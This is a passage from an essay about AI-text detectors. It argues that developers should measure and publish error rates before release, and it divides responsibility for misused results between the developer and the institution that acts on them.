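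Delay would still do some harm, because teachers will go on using classifiers, some of them poor, while a developer tests its tool. That is a reason to publish independent comparisons of the available classifiers, such as Jabarian and Imas's, and to give researchers early access to the new tool, but it doesn't justify giving teachers another detector whose errors nobody has measured.

### Can a developer be responsible for how others use results?

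A developer can't control how every disciplinary panel or recruiter uses a detector's results. A recruiter who dislikes AI may reject a cover letter marked as AI-generated, whatever the tool's instructions say. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares such marks to a badge of shame in its title. If readers see them that way, even a perfectly accurate detector that explains its results clearly will lead to some unfair decisions.

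But a developer has more control than this objection suggests. It chooses the cutoff, the wording of results, the minimum text length and who gets access, and all of these affect how often a user reaches a wrong conclusion. The experience with OpenAI's classifier also made misuse predictable, so a developer that now releases a detector to schools with only a warning can't reasonably say it didn't expect anyone to rely on the result alone.

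The developer should be responsible for what it can foresee and change. The institution is responsible for its own decision, including whether its rules allowed the AI use that the detector found. No setting in Turnitin's software would have made Adelphi's officer consider the contrary results. Courts and complaints bodies can correct such decisions much more easily if the developer has published the error rates that show how little a particular flag proves.
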